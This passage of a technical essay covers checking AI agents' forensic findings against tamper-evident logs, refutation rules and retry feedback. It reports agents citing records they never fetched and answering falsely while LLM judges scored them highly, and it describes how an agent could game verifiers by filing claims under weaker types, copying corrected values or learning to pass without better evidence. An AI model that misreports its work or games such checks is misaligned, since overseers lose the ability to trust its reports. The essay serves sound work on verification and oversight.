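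A true answer isn't enough if the evidence supplied doesn't support it. Four of Sonnet's 26 claims and nine of Luna's 21 were false, and the evidence gave no way to tell them from the true ones. An investigator who accepted all of Sonnet's claims would have reported four citations that the agent never made. Sonnet's 22 true claims were no use as evidence either, because nobody could have defended them by pointing to a record. Asking a second model wouldn't have fixed this. In 11 cases both models gave the same unsupported answer, and although all 11 answers were true, the agreement didn't show what the identifier referred to.

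The table did more to support Sonnet's guesses with evidence than to correct its false answers. Across all 64 cases, the number of Sonnet's answers that the evidence justified rose from 26 to 49, while the number that agreed with the full log rose only from 46 to 49. In the worked example, Sonnet guessed correctly without the table and gave the same answer with it, this time supported by evidence. A checker should therefore record which evidence it had when it accepted a finding.

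Even with the table, each model got 15 of the 64 cases wrong, often by adding a record that didn't belong or by refusing to decide when the evidence was sufficient. An ordinary program that matched strings and looked up identifiers gave the justified answer in every case, with and without the table. This is expected, because the researchers also derived the correct answers by matching and lookup, but it is a good reason to leave this step to code.

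The study is small, with 64 cases from 13 tasks at one simulated bank and one answer from each model per case and condition. The improvement was clear for Sonnet, but the data for Luna are barely enough to rule out no effect. The researchers also removed the table on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one.

### Whether the agent ever retrieved the evidence

A binding can be correct even if the agent never looked at the record, for instance because it guessed a common value. If the log lists the records that each call returned, code can require that the agent received the cited record before it submitted the finding.

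*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) is a test built around this idea. It gives separate scores to an agent's answer and to its trace, the recorded searches and retrievals that led to the answer. Both scores come from fixed rules, with no model as judge. The test data describe 22,530 events over 60 days at an invented company, spread across systems such as email, chat and a document store.

In one case, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether somebody had created a certain document involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March. It answered that no such document existed, and cited a meeting and another document as support. The document did exist, but the agent had never fetched it. Two LLM judges read the question and the answer, and scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85. One of them credited the agent with having checked all the activity in the document store on that date.

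The paper's abstract contrasts these scores with a GroundEval score of 0.000, but that is the score for the answer alone, which was wrong. The trace scored 0.273. For questions about absence, the answer counts for 30% of the total and the trace for 70%, so the total score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. The judges also saw neither the trace nor the correct answer, so they couldn't check what the agent had done. The case shows that a judge can't assess a search from a description of it, but not how the same judges would have done with the trace.

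On the 39 questions about absence, the agent's average answer score was 0.359 with its search tools and 0.487 with no access to the data. Flynt describes the second figure as close to chance. Judged by answers alone, guessing looked better than searching, even though a guess has no evidence behind it. These results come from one model and an invented company, and I wouldn't expect the gap to be the same size in other settings.

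A claim that something is absent needs a different check, because there is no record to tie it to. Flynt lists in advance the places where the thing would be if it existed, and measures how many of them the agent searched. In the forensic example, a finding that the clean machine never contacted 185.220.101.5 would require both a logged call that listed the machine's network connections and the complete output of that call.

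*EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, also distinguishes a correct answer from a verified one. An agent that gives the right price without having seen it on the site can succeed at the task and still fail on evidence. The benchmark uses an LLM judge to read the screenshots, though.

### What the log must guarantee

All these checks read the log, so they can't be more reliable than it is. The most basic requirement is that the surrounding software writes the log, because a model that kept its own list of tool calls could invent an entry as easily as a finding. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) places a separate program between the agent and its tools. This program signs every call and response outside the agent's process. Its entries distinguish a call that never ran from one that ran and failed, so an agent can't present either as a search that found nothing.

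The log should also be append-only, meaning that the software adds entries but never changes or deletes them. It should store a *hash* of each output, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Changing the text almost certainly changes the hash, so a later reader can tell whether a saved output is still the original. *mulder* stores such a hash for every tool call.

Finally, anyone who copies, shortens or exports the log has to keep the identifiers and the table that resolves them. *witness* makes this easier by computing a tool call's identifier from the tool, its arguments and the hash of its output. Processing the same evidence again then produces the same identifiers, whereas a simple counter could assign different numbers the second time.

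### Hash chains and missing entries

Separate hashes don't protect against someone who can edit the log, because that person can change an output and replace its hash. A *hash chain* makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, the hash of entry *i* is

*h<sub>i</sub>* = SHA-256(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>*)

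where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the content of the entry and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that entry 6 was built on. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every hash from entry 5 onwards.

Checking the chain alone can't detect that its last entries are missing. If somebody deletes the last 10 entries from a log of 100, each of the remaining 90 still matches the one before it. The result is identical to a log that stopped at entry 90.

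The remedy is to keep the number of entries and the latest hash where an attacker can't change them. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for genome designs, accepts both values from outside when it verifies its log. The paper warns that without these outside values, someone with full control of the log could also rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. Checking against the latest hash stored elsewhere exposes that too.

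*witness* had the missing-tail problem, which its developer found himself. His fix uses the final report, which records the state of the chain when it is issued. If someone later cuts the chain back to an earlier point, checking it against the report reveals the loss. Entries added after the latest report don't have this protection until the tool issues another.

Another weak point in his tool was that it checks findings against a searchable copy of the records, not the chain itself. That copy could change without breaking the chain, so the verification command compares the two.

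A hash chain also can't reveal that an event was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, states that it guarantees the integrity of recorded events but not that every event reaches the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log the harness kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

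How much missing log entries matter depends on the finding. One genuine record is enough to show that rundll32.exe had process 1332 as its parent. But a finding that the agent searched everywhere and found nothing, or that it never altered the evidence, requires a log that would have recorded anything that contradicted it.

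## Checking the conclusion drawn from the evidence

Finding C, that svchost.exe contacted an external command server at 172.16.4.10:8080, passes both the quotation search and the comparison of record, field and value. It is still wrong, because 172.16.4.10 is a private address, which can only belong to a machine on an internal network. Both checks miss the mistake because the record has no field that code could compare with the words "external command server".

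### Refutation rules and their three outcomes

Code can catch this kind of mistake if a developer has written down what would disprove the claim. A *refutation rule* is a query or condition, fixed in advance, whose result would show a type of finding to be wrong. For findings about external command servers, one rule is that a private address refutes the claim. RFC 1918, the specification that sets these addresses aside, defines three ranges:

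- 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255
- 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255
- 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255

The code has to compare the parts of an address as numbers, because a text match on "172.16" would wrongly count the public address 172.160.4.10 as private and miss the private address 172.20.4.10.

In *witness*, the agent declares the type of each finding, and the type determines which rules apply. An agent could get around such a system by filing a serious accusation under a type with weaker rules. To prevent this, code could write the main sentence of each finding from its declared type, so that a finding filed as a plain observation can't mention a command server.

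Some rules need the output of a second tool. Intruders often inject code into the memory of a legitimate program that is already running. To test a claim of injected code, *witness* checks the output of malfind, a Volatility plugin that lists suspicious regions of a process's memory. On the clean machine, malfind had run and returned no rows for svchost.exe, process 2332, so *witness* rejected the claim that this process contained injected code. On the compromised machine, nobody had run malfind, so the rule couldn't produce a result.

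A general version of the check looks like this:

```
check_conclusion(finding):
    results = []
    for rule in RULES[finding.type]:
        if rule needs a tool that never ran on finding.machine:
            add UNAVAILABLE to results
        else if the evidence meets the rule's refuting condition:
            add REFUTED to results
    if REFUTED in results:       return REFUTED
    if UNAVAILABLE in results:   return UNAVAILABLE
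    return CORROBORATED
```

| Outcome | What happened | What *witness* does |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The code looked for refuting evidence and found it | Rejects the finding and logs the reason |
| Corroborated | The code looked for refuting evidence and didn't find it | Accepts the finding |
| Unavailable | Nobody ran the tool that would have supplied the evidence | Rejects the finding and tells the agent which tool to run |

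The developer calls a finding that passes these checks "corroborated", which slightly overstates what passing shows. A finding can pass because its rules are weak, and in the code above, a type with no rules would always pass.

The third outcome must not count as a pass, because an agent could then get more findings accepted by running fewer tools, and the least examined machine would end up with the most findings against it. It shouldn't count as a refutation either, because the log would then record an untested claim as false. The rules also have to apply to each machine separately. Otherwise the empty malfind result from the clean machine could settle a claim about the compromised one.

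Systems with only two verdicts have trouble representing an unfinished check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, which grades recorded agent runs against lists of criteria and marks each criterion MET or UNMET. If Sauron runs out of time or budget, it marks the remaining criteria UNMET and adds a note that evidence is missing. Any program that reads only the verdict will treat the unfinished check as a failure. In the paper's tests, Sauron's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and only two of those differences came from an exhausted budget.

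New evidence can also arrive after a finding has passed. *witness* can rerun its rules on all accepted findings and retract those that no longer pass, but it keeps the original entries in the log. So far the developer has tested this only with an artificial finding type, because new evidence can't turn a pass into a refutation under the rules he currently ships.

### What an empty result supports

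The malfind rule wrongly treats an empty result as proof that there is no injected code. Volatility Foundation's *Command Reference Mal*, the documentation for Volatility 2, warns that malfind doesn't detect code libraries that an intruder injects through Windows' normal loading function. Those libraries aren't hidden, and a different command lists them. According to *TLSCheck 2.0* (2026), malfind concentrates on memory regions that are both writable and executable. Block and Dewald (2019) studied several ways injected code can go undetected by the tools of the time, one of which can happen by accident through the operating system's normal handling of memory.

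The empty result shows that malfind listed nothing suspicious in process 2332. *witness* was right to reject the finding because the agent had no evidence of injected code, but the log should record the claim as unsupported rather than refuted.

More generally, an empty result supports "none found" only for the tool, the scope and the time of the search. For a claim that *X* does not occur in some body of evidence *S*, code can check four things:

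1. The logged tool runs cover all of *S*.
2. Every run finished without an error.
3. The software stored the complete output.
4. The output contains no match for *X*.

Code usually can't check whether the tool would have shown *X* if *X* had been there, but a developer can at least try the tool on a sample known to contain *X*.

In Sauron, Sanayei and colleagues similarly require the scope of an absence claim to match the source that the system checked. To confirm that an agent never called a certain tool, code checks every recorded call. Finding no matches in part of the record or in a shortened view isn't enough. This matters because Sauron's own queries shorten long content. For example, Sauron reads only the first 6,000 characters of an event unless it requests more.

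Even a complete check of the tool calls supports only a narrow claim. If the log has no call to a tool named "send_email", the agent didn't use that tool, but it could have sent the message another way. Sanayei and colleagues therefore don't treat a missing call as enough to establish a broader claim about behaviour.

A claim about "all" or "every" item needs evidence that covers every item. If an agent reports that all 57 processes on a machine are harmless, correct evidence about only 20 of them is insufficient. When the items have identifiers, code can compare the list of items checked with the full list. Sauron uses a model call to judge coverage for some of these claims.

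### A wrong conclusion from a complete search

A complete search can still be too narrow. In his account of *find-evil*, vinayvobbili describes how the agent found only internal addresses among the compromised machine's network connections and first concluded that there was no external command server. One of those addresses, 172.16.4.10:8080, belonged to a proxy, a server that passes on internet traffic for other machines. The intruder's traffic went out through this proxy, so the outside server never appeared among the connections.

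The list was accurate, but it shows only the machines at the other end of each direct connection. The private-address rule refutes finding C's claim that the command server is at 172.16.4.10, but for the same reason it doesn't rule out that svchost.exe reached an outside server through the proxy. An investigator would have to check that in other evidence, such as the proxy's logs.

In VERDICT, another open-source forensic agent, a "NO_EVIL" verdict covers only the types of evidence that the agent examined, as *Verdict Semantics* explains. A separate file records, for each type, whether the evidence was available, whether the agent tried to read it, and whether it succeeded. If the agent registers a disk image but never reads its files, the verdict has to be "INDETERMINATE".

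VERDICT's *Red-Team Challenge* includes test cases in which the software can't read some of the evidence. In one, the only sign of an attack is in an unsupported type of file. In another, an event log is damaged and the parser fails. The software must report the gap in both cases, and it fails if it reports the machine as clean.

Some evidence shows presence more reliably than absence. VERDICT's *False-Positive Prevention* rates the risk of error from Windows Prefetch files, which record programs that have run, as low for presence but medium for absence. This makes sense because Windows deletes old Prefetch files and an administrator can switch the feature off.

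What the agent can claim also depends on when the evidence was collected. A copy of memory captures one moment and may contain no trace of a connection that ended earlier. A live system can change, so even a correct observation may be outdated before the agent reports it.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system that decides whether a group of agents has correctly changed the configuration of a computer network. It counts every successful configuration command and treats all observations from before the latest command as out of date. In nine test cases, the researchers caused a network fault and kept the observations from before it. A method that judged only the content of the observations accepted all nine cases, while EvidenceNet's fixed checks rejected them all. Even an unrelated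 change forces the system to collect all its observations again, and it can't detect changes that bypass the software.

### Counts and totals

Counts and totals are easier to check because code can recompute them. The finding includes a number and a query, the code runs the query on the stored records, and the result must match the number.

The hard part is choosing the right query. The process list from the compromised machine has 57 records, but some of them have an exit time, which means that the process had already ended. If the agent reports 57 running processes, a count of all records will wrongly confirm it. The correct query is

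running = number of process records whose exit time is empty

and it gives a lower number.

The developer also has to define what counts as one item. The same machine's memory contains seven copies of one command line, each cut off at a different point. An agent that counted matches might report seven separate commands. *witness* decodes all seven to a single payload, the hidden content of the command, and marks the shorter copies as parts of the longest. The *witness* log has the same ambiguity because identical rejections share an entry. In the developer's large test, 564 rejections appear as 406 log entries.

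In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report lists $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent retrieved lists $1,832.48. Reading the report alone wouldn't reveal the error, since $1,147 is a plausible amount.

Sauron's investigating model can write and run Python code for calculations, and the software stores the code with its output so that others can inspect it. The arithmetic is then reliable, but the model may still select the wrong rows. A query that a developer writes in advance avoids this, but it covers only the totals the developer anticipated. In either case, the code should add money in whole cents, because ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent most decimal fractions exactly.

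Recomputing a number also doesn't show how literally to read a requirement. One criterion required a report to state debt payments of $2,040. The report listed payments of $1,470 and $570 without adding them up. Sauron accepted this because the sum was right, but the human graders did not accept it.

### How well *witness* sorted its test claims

The developer's accuracy run tested conclusions as well as bindings, and *witness* sorted all 1,083 scripted claims correctly. The wrong claims included ones that swapped digits in a process number, described internal addresses as external command servers, or reported injected code on the machine where malfind had never run.

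The run had some good safeguards. A separate program read the claimed values from the raw tool output, so a parser that dropped a row would have caused a visible mismatch. The developer also checked whether each rejection gave the right reason, and found a bug. *witness* had correctly rejected 57 claims that their cited records didn't support, but it logged that no process with the given number existed. An agent using that explanation to correct its finding would have looked for the wrong problem.

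Still, a perfect score here is weak evidence of how *witness* would perform on a new case. The developer wrote both the claims and the rules that sort them, and the claims aren't independent. A single correct rule is enough to reject all 168 claims that an internal address belonged to an external command server.

Neither machine's connection list contains a public internet address, so the run never tested whether *witness* would accept a true claim about an external server in that list. A broken rule that rejected every such claim would have scored just as well. The developer tests acceptance separately with artificial data.

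The most important limitation is a *false rejection*. According to the developer, the intruder's real command domain was www.venetodns.trade, but *witness* does not report it as a command domain. In the captured evidence, the name appears only among loose strings from the machine's memory, which can also include domains from any email the user has opened. Nothing links this domain to a program that ran, so *witness* classes the claim as unproven and specifies what evidence would settle it.

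This rejection doesn't lower the score, because the run measured whether *witness* accepts claims that the captured evidence supports, not how much of the intrusion it finds. The case also includes a disk image with logs of executed programs and PowerShell commands, which might have provided the missing link, but the developer had no export of those logs.

The earlier tool, *find-evil*, reported the domain as confirmed. The developer wrote of that run that the domain came from the text of a PowerShell command, which the later tool, *witness*, could not establish. But *find-evil* missed a second suspicious host name, ending in wagonwheelgifts.com. *witness* found this name by decoding a command line twice, and accepted it because it came from something that had run.

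The stricter rule removed a true claim because the evidence didn't support it, which left a dangerous domain out of the accepted findings. A responder who blocked only the domains in those findings would have missed it. The report should therefore list unproven claims separately, with the evidence each one still needs.

An answer key written by someone else can reveal gaps that a developer's own test cases miss. In VERDICT's *accuracy report*, the agent found only 7 of 14 expected facts in a public practice case from NIST. The missing facts were in types of evidence that the software had not yet parsed, including browser history and records of USB devices. This score isn't directly comparable with the one from the accuracy run of *witness*, because the NIST case measures how much an agent discovers, while the *witness* run started with the claims already written.

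### Fixed rules compared with LLM verifiers

EvidenceNet uses an LLM verifier in addition to its fixed checks. The verifier can block a result that passed the fixed checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. Zhang, Huang and Qiu tested whether it would detect faults that the fixed checks didn't cover.

They started with six clean dossiers, each containing the evidence for one successful network task, and made four altered copies of each. Every copy had one visible defect:

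- It included an outdated snapshot.
- It attributed some output to a command that was not on the task's list.
- A later observation contradicted an earlier one.
- It presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device.

Before the comparison, the researchers wrote a small rule-based checker for these four defects. They kept it out of EvidenceNet's normal checks and hid it from the verifiers.

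| Checker | Clean dossiers accepted | Altered dossiers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Rule-based checker | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

Each model assessed every dossier three times and reached the same decision each time. Asking the models again, or taking a majority vote between the two, would not have caught any of the defects.

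The rule-based checker's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it works in general, because its rules were written for exactly these defects. The 24 altered dossiers also contain only four kinds of defect in six contexts. Six clean dossiers are too few to estimate the false rejection rate. Even if they were a random sample, accepting all six would be compatible with a rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level.

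The result for the LLM verifiers is more informative. Both accepted defects that were visible in the text and simple enough for exact rules to catch, which is a good reason to check for known, well-defined defects with code. The experiment doesn't show that rules are better than models at finding unfamiliar defects, as the researchers acknowledge, because it included only defects that the rules had anticipated. Both verifiers were also relatively small models, and a stronger one might have done better.

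The results for Sauron are more favourable to models. Its investigating model proposes individual claims and cites a source for each. Code checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. Claims that need interpretation are checked by a separate model call, which is given only the claim and the cited material.

Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of this system and measured the effect on 860 decisions, using GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the F1 score, which combines how many failures a checker finds with how often its alarms are correct. The full system scored 0.96 out of 1. The score didn't change when a model did the exact checks instead of code, so code added no measurable accuracy in this test, although exact claims were fairly rare in it. Removing the model's checks of interpretive claims lowered the score by 0.03.

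Access to the record of the agent's actions mattered much more. Without it, Sauron's score fell by 0.15. In another test with planted faults, Sauron detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other LLM-based graders that received the full record detected 74% and 84%, with more false alarms.

The difference from EvidenceNet may come from the stronger model or the narrower question. Sauron's checking model compares one claim with the material it cites, whereas the EvidenceNet verifiers had to detect a defect somewhere in a whole dossier. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text written to influence the verifier could still mislead the model-based checks, and they didn't test Sauron against an agent trained to exploit it.

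Both kinds of check are therefore useful, but once a reviewer has identified an error and can define it exactly, a rule should catch it. VERDICT has a similar policy. When it fails one of its red-team tests, the developers have to add a parser, a procedural step, a check, a confidence-level rule or a stated limitation, and telling the model to be more careful doesn't count as a fix.

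## Corrective instructions and the effect of a retry

Code writes the corrective instruction for a rejected finding from a template, so for each rule the developer has to decide in advance what the agent will read before it tries again. That decision greatly affects how many failures the agent repairs. A retry also gives a wrong finding another chance to pass, which is easy to overlook.

### What the instruction should contain

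A useful instruction names the rule that failed, the exact string that failed it, the record that the code consulted, and the steps the agent may take next. For finding A, which gives the parent process as 1233 instead of 1332, a poor instruction would be:

```
Finding rejected: invalid evidence. Check your work and try again.
```

The agent can't tell from this whether the process number, the parent or the cited record is wrong, so it may change something that was right. A better instruction would be:

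```
Finding rejected.
Rule:    the cited field must hold the stated value
Stated:  parent = "1233"
Record:  compromised machine, process list, process 3720
Result:  the parent field of this record holds another value
Next, do one of the following:
  1. Read the record again and correct the finding.
  2. Cite a different record that supports the finding.
  3. Reduce the finding to what the record supports.
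  4. Withdraw the finding.
```

The last two steps are necessary because some findings have no correct version. For example, no record contains the address in finding B, so if the instruction only demands a valid quotation, the agent can comply only by quoting something else, such as an unrelated address from the same list. It should be able to withdraw the finding instead. For finding C, the agent could drop the words "external command server" and report a connection to an internal address, which is true. A finding that depends on a missing link between records can also stay in the output with an unresolved status, as Yun and colleagues recommend.

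*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) measured which parts of such a message help. Two small models played 50 text adventure games, writing a plan of up to four commands for each. Code ran the plan and returned a message if a command was invalid. Each model had four calls per game, and every retry included the rejected plan.

| Message after an invalid command | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
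|---|---|---|
| The game's original error | 14 | 8 |
| The position of the command and its text | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands, in named fields | 36 | 29 |

Pointing out the faulty command barely helped, but adding a list of up to 12 commands that were valid at that point roughly doubled or tripled the number of wins. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. After seeing the list, it replaced that command with a valid one and won. Prose and named fields worked about equally well. On a subset of 15 games, when the model saw only the original error, it won no more games with a limit of eight calls than with a limit of four.

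A forensic checker shouldn't copy this design exactly. In the games, a valid command is only a possible move, and the game separately determines whether the whole plan wins. A finding is often not tested again after the checks, so if the checker listed the values that would pass, the agent could pick one without evidence. The checker can safely list the permitted steps or the field names in a record.

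The wording of a corrective message also matters when the content is nearly the same. In an experiment by Handschuh and colleagues, a model made a punctuation error while writing rules in a formal language. When the checker returned "expected ';'", the model repaired the rule at the first request in 5 of 10 runs. When the message told it to separate the items with a semicolon instead of a comma, it succeeded in 10 of 10 runs from the same faulty drafts. In a larger set of 36 drafts, messages that named the fix raised the number of repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

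### Whether to show the correct value

The better instruction for finding A leaves out the number 1332, although the code could easily print it. Some checkers do show such values. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based validator that reports each mismatched attribute with its values.

Showing the agent the correct value works well if it only swapped two digits, but is riskier if it misread the evidence. Suppose the agent thought that process 1233 was an ordinary Windows service and concluded that rundll32.exe had started normally. After seeing the correct number, it could change 1233 to 1332 and resubmit the finding with the same conclusion. The finding would then pass the field comparison, even though process 1332 is powershell.exe and the conclusion no longer follows.

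A reasonable compromise is to name the record and make the agent retrieve it again. The agent then sees the other fields, and the log records the retrieval. If the software prints the value, it should at least rerun every check on the revised finding and on any other finding that relied on the old number. Copying text from the record into the instruction is also a security risk, because an intruder may have written that text and the agent is supposed to follow the instruction.

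*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) provides some evidence that models can revise a claim properly when they receive the evidence itself. Qwen3-32B had to answer questions about small tables in which one field was missing. It could look up the field with a single tool call and was told not to guess. In 33 of 512 responses, it still gave a definite answer without the missing value.

Bronder then restored each of these 33 conversations to the point of the unsupported answer and continued it in three ways. The tool's replies were identical except for one character.

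| Content of the tool's reply | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Evidence against its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| Evidence for its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No information about the missing field | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The uninformative reply, which is similar to telling an agent to try again, had no effect. The model's ability to withdraw an answer also depended on the task explicitly allowing "not established" as a response. The results come from one model and artificial tables. A second model, Gemma 4, always looked up the missing field, so there was nothing to repair.

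### Retry messages in a citation checker

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, publish the full text of their retry messages. They study systems in which several agents search the web and write a report with citations. To find which agent introduced an error, they have an LLM, gpt-5-mini, copy out the passages that support a given sentence. Code then checks that each passage appears verbatim in the text the agent had received. The retry messages therefore correct only gpt-5-mini, not the agents that wrote the report.

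There are two corrective messages, for different failures. If some passages don't match, the first message lists them and tells the model only to copy text "character-for-character". The original prompt still allows the model to answer that nothing supports the sentence, but a reminder would be useful, since a passage that doesn't match may not exist at all.

If all the passages match, a separate LLM call assesses whether together they support the sentence. When its verdict differs from the first model's, the second message gives the model three options:

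- extract more or better passages
- change its rating of how well each document supports the sentence
- declare the sentence unsupported

These options would suit forensic findings well, because two of them let the model claim less. However, the message also includes the separate call's verdict and an instruction that the model's rating must agree with it. The model may raise its rating as well as lower it, so it could comply by adopting the verdict without rereading the documents. Showing the correct value carries the same risk.

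The software allows up to five retries and then excludes the case from the results. If difficult sentences fail more often, these exclusions could make the results look better than they should. The main text doesn't report how often a retry succeeded. The paper reports a gain of about five percentage points in citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, but this came from two changes to the research system itself. The main agent was instructed not to use uncited information, and it received source excerpts instead of other agents' notes.

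### What earlier and recent studies found

In 2023, several researchers had models criticise their own answers and revise them. Handschuh and colleagues describe two relevant studies from 2024. Huang and colleagues showed that the reported gains depended on an "oracle" that stopped the revisions at the right moment, using information that a deployed system wouldn't have. Without an outside signal, self-correction lowered accuracy. Kambhampati and colleagues used a reliable validator to return errors to a model that was writing plans, which raised the share of executable plans in one planning domain from about 12% to 82%.

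These results made external checkers look clearly better than self-criticism, but comparing one attempt with several can exaggerate the value of the feedback, because the model might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in realistic conversations without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it. A developer who compared only the original answers with the final ones would have credited the feedback with all of the repairs. The feedback in this study came from users, so the size of the gain may differ for code checks.

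Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separate these effects more carefully. Two models wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. For each problem, the researchers took one failed proof and varied what the model saw before trying again. Each model made four independent attempts per condition.

| What the model saw besides the problem and the instruction | Solved by Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
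|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so a fresh attempt | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Seeing its own failed proof made each model much less successful. DeepSeek-Prover copied the failed proof exactly in 60.8% of its attempts. The error message helped Qwen recover most of the loss, mainly on proofs in an outdated version of Lean, but didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. No form of feedback was clearly better than a fresh attempt for either model.

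Longer series of attempts didn't change this. On a separate set of 11 problems, Qwen solved 44.5% within 64 attempts when it saw its earlier failures and their error messages, compared with 62.8% when it started afresh each time. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance. The gap was much larger for DeepSeek-Prover, which solved 24.5% when it saw its earlier failures and 75.3% when it started afresh. The repair prompts averaged over 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for the fresh attempts.

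This doesn't necessarily contradict Ray and Goyal, because their messages gave the model information it didn't already have, the commands that would work at that point, and they never compared a retry with a fresh start. The Lean results suggest that, for findings, the software could discard the failed draft and send only the rule, the rejected string and the record. But a finding usually needs much less text than a proof, so the old version may influence the model less, and redoing a whole investigation would be expensive. None of these studies tested forensic findings.

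Even good feedback may not have its full effect. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist external feedback and that changing how answers were sampled helped only modestly. It ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data, but couldn't determine the cause.

Feedback also can't repair an error that the check doesn't detect. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), ordinary code checked mathematical identities while a model was still reasoning, and returned any violations to the model. The code found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Accuracy improved on the flagged answers, but the others received no correction. In Ray and Goyal's test with 15 programming tasks, the only faulty program passed the visible test, so the model never received an error message.

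### How retries change the error rate

A simple calculation shows how many wrong findings the retries let through. For each attempt, let

- *t* be the probability that the finding is right and passes
- *f* be the probability that it is wrong and passes
- *r* be the probability that the checks reject it

These add up to 1. The agent reaches a second attempt only if the first one fails, which happens with probability *r*, and a third only if both fail, with probability *r*<sup>2</sup>. If the attempts are independent, the probability of accepting a wrong finding within *k* attempts is

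*f* + *rf* + *r*<sup>2</sup>*f* + … + *r*<sup>k−1</sup>*f* = *f*(1 − *r*<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − *r*)

Replacing *f* with *t* in the numerator gives the probability of accepting a correct one. The table uses *f* = 5% in all four rows, with *t* = 70% where the evidence supports some version of the finding and *t* = 0 where it supports none.

| Case | Right finding accepted | Wrong finding accepted | Nothing accepted |
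|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports a version, 1 attempt | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Evidence supports a version, up to 3 attempts | 91.9% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Evidence supports no version, 1 attempt | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Evidence supports no version, up to 3 attempts | 0% | 14.3% | 85.7% |

In the supported case, retrying seems worthwhile because it adds almost 22 points of right findings and only 1.6 points of wrong ones. The share of accepted findings that are wrong stays at *f*/(*t* + *f*), or 6.7%, however many attempts the agent has. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same result for steps in a chain of reasoning.

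The result is much worse for unsupported findings, since every additional acceptance is an error. With ten attempts, the probability of a false acceptance would be 40%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the limit for unlimited attempts, which in this notation is *f*/(1 − *r*). Here the limit is 1, so a wrong finding would be certain to pass eventually.

A real investigation contains both cases, and the software can't distinguish them. Suppose the evidence supports some version of 80 out of 100 findings and no version of the other 20. After one attempt, the report contains 56 right findings and 5 wrong ones, so 8.2% are wrong. After up to three attempts, it contains 73.5 right and 8.1 wrong on average, and the share that are wrong rises to 9.9%.

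The share of rejected findings that have no correct version rises from 49% after the first attempt to 78% after the second, because supported findings pass and leave the queue while most unsupported ones stay. An instruction that offers no way to withdraw a finding therefore becomes less appropriate with every retry. If the agent withdrew half of the unsupported findings after each rejection, the probability of accepting a wrong version within three attempts would fall from 14.3% to 8.5%.

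*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same kind of limit in programming tasks. Models wrote new solutions until one passed the tests, but the tests were incomplete and passed some faulty programs. When the harm from accepting a faulty program was counted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Weaker models produced more false acceptances, so extra attempts couldn't bring them up to the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model.

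### When the attempts are not independent

Real retries are rarely independent, because the agent usually remembers its previous attempt and has read the corrective instruction. The three probabilities can then change from one attempt to the next. With *f*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>i</sub> as the values for attempt *i*, given that all earlier attempts failed, the probability of a false acceptance within three attempts is

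*f*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub>

A retry after a corrective instruction can do better or worse than an independent retry. A clear instruction may make a correct finding more likely and prevent further errors. Resubmitting the same text gains nothing, though it adds no false acceptances, and the software should stop such repeats.

The danger is that the agent may learn from the instructions how to pass without improving its evidence. If *f* for an unsupported finding rises from 5% on the first attempt to 15% on the second and 30% on the third, the total chance of passing within three attempts is about 43%, three times the figure for independent attempts. The increases are invented, but they illustrate why one average error rate isn't enough. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) similarly requires a limit on the error rate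 of each attempt given everything that came before, and describes this as a stronger condition than a good average on a fixed set of test cases.

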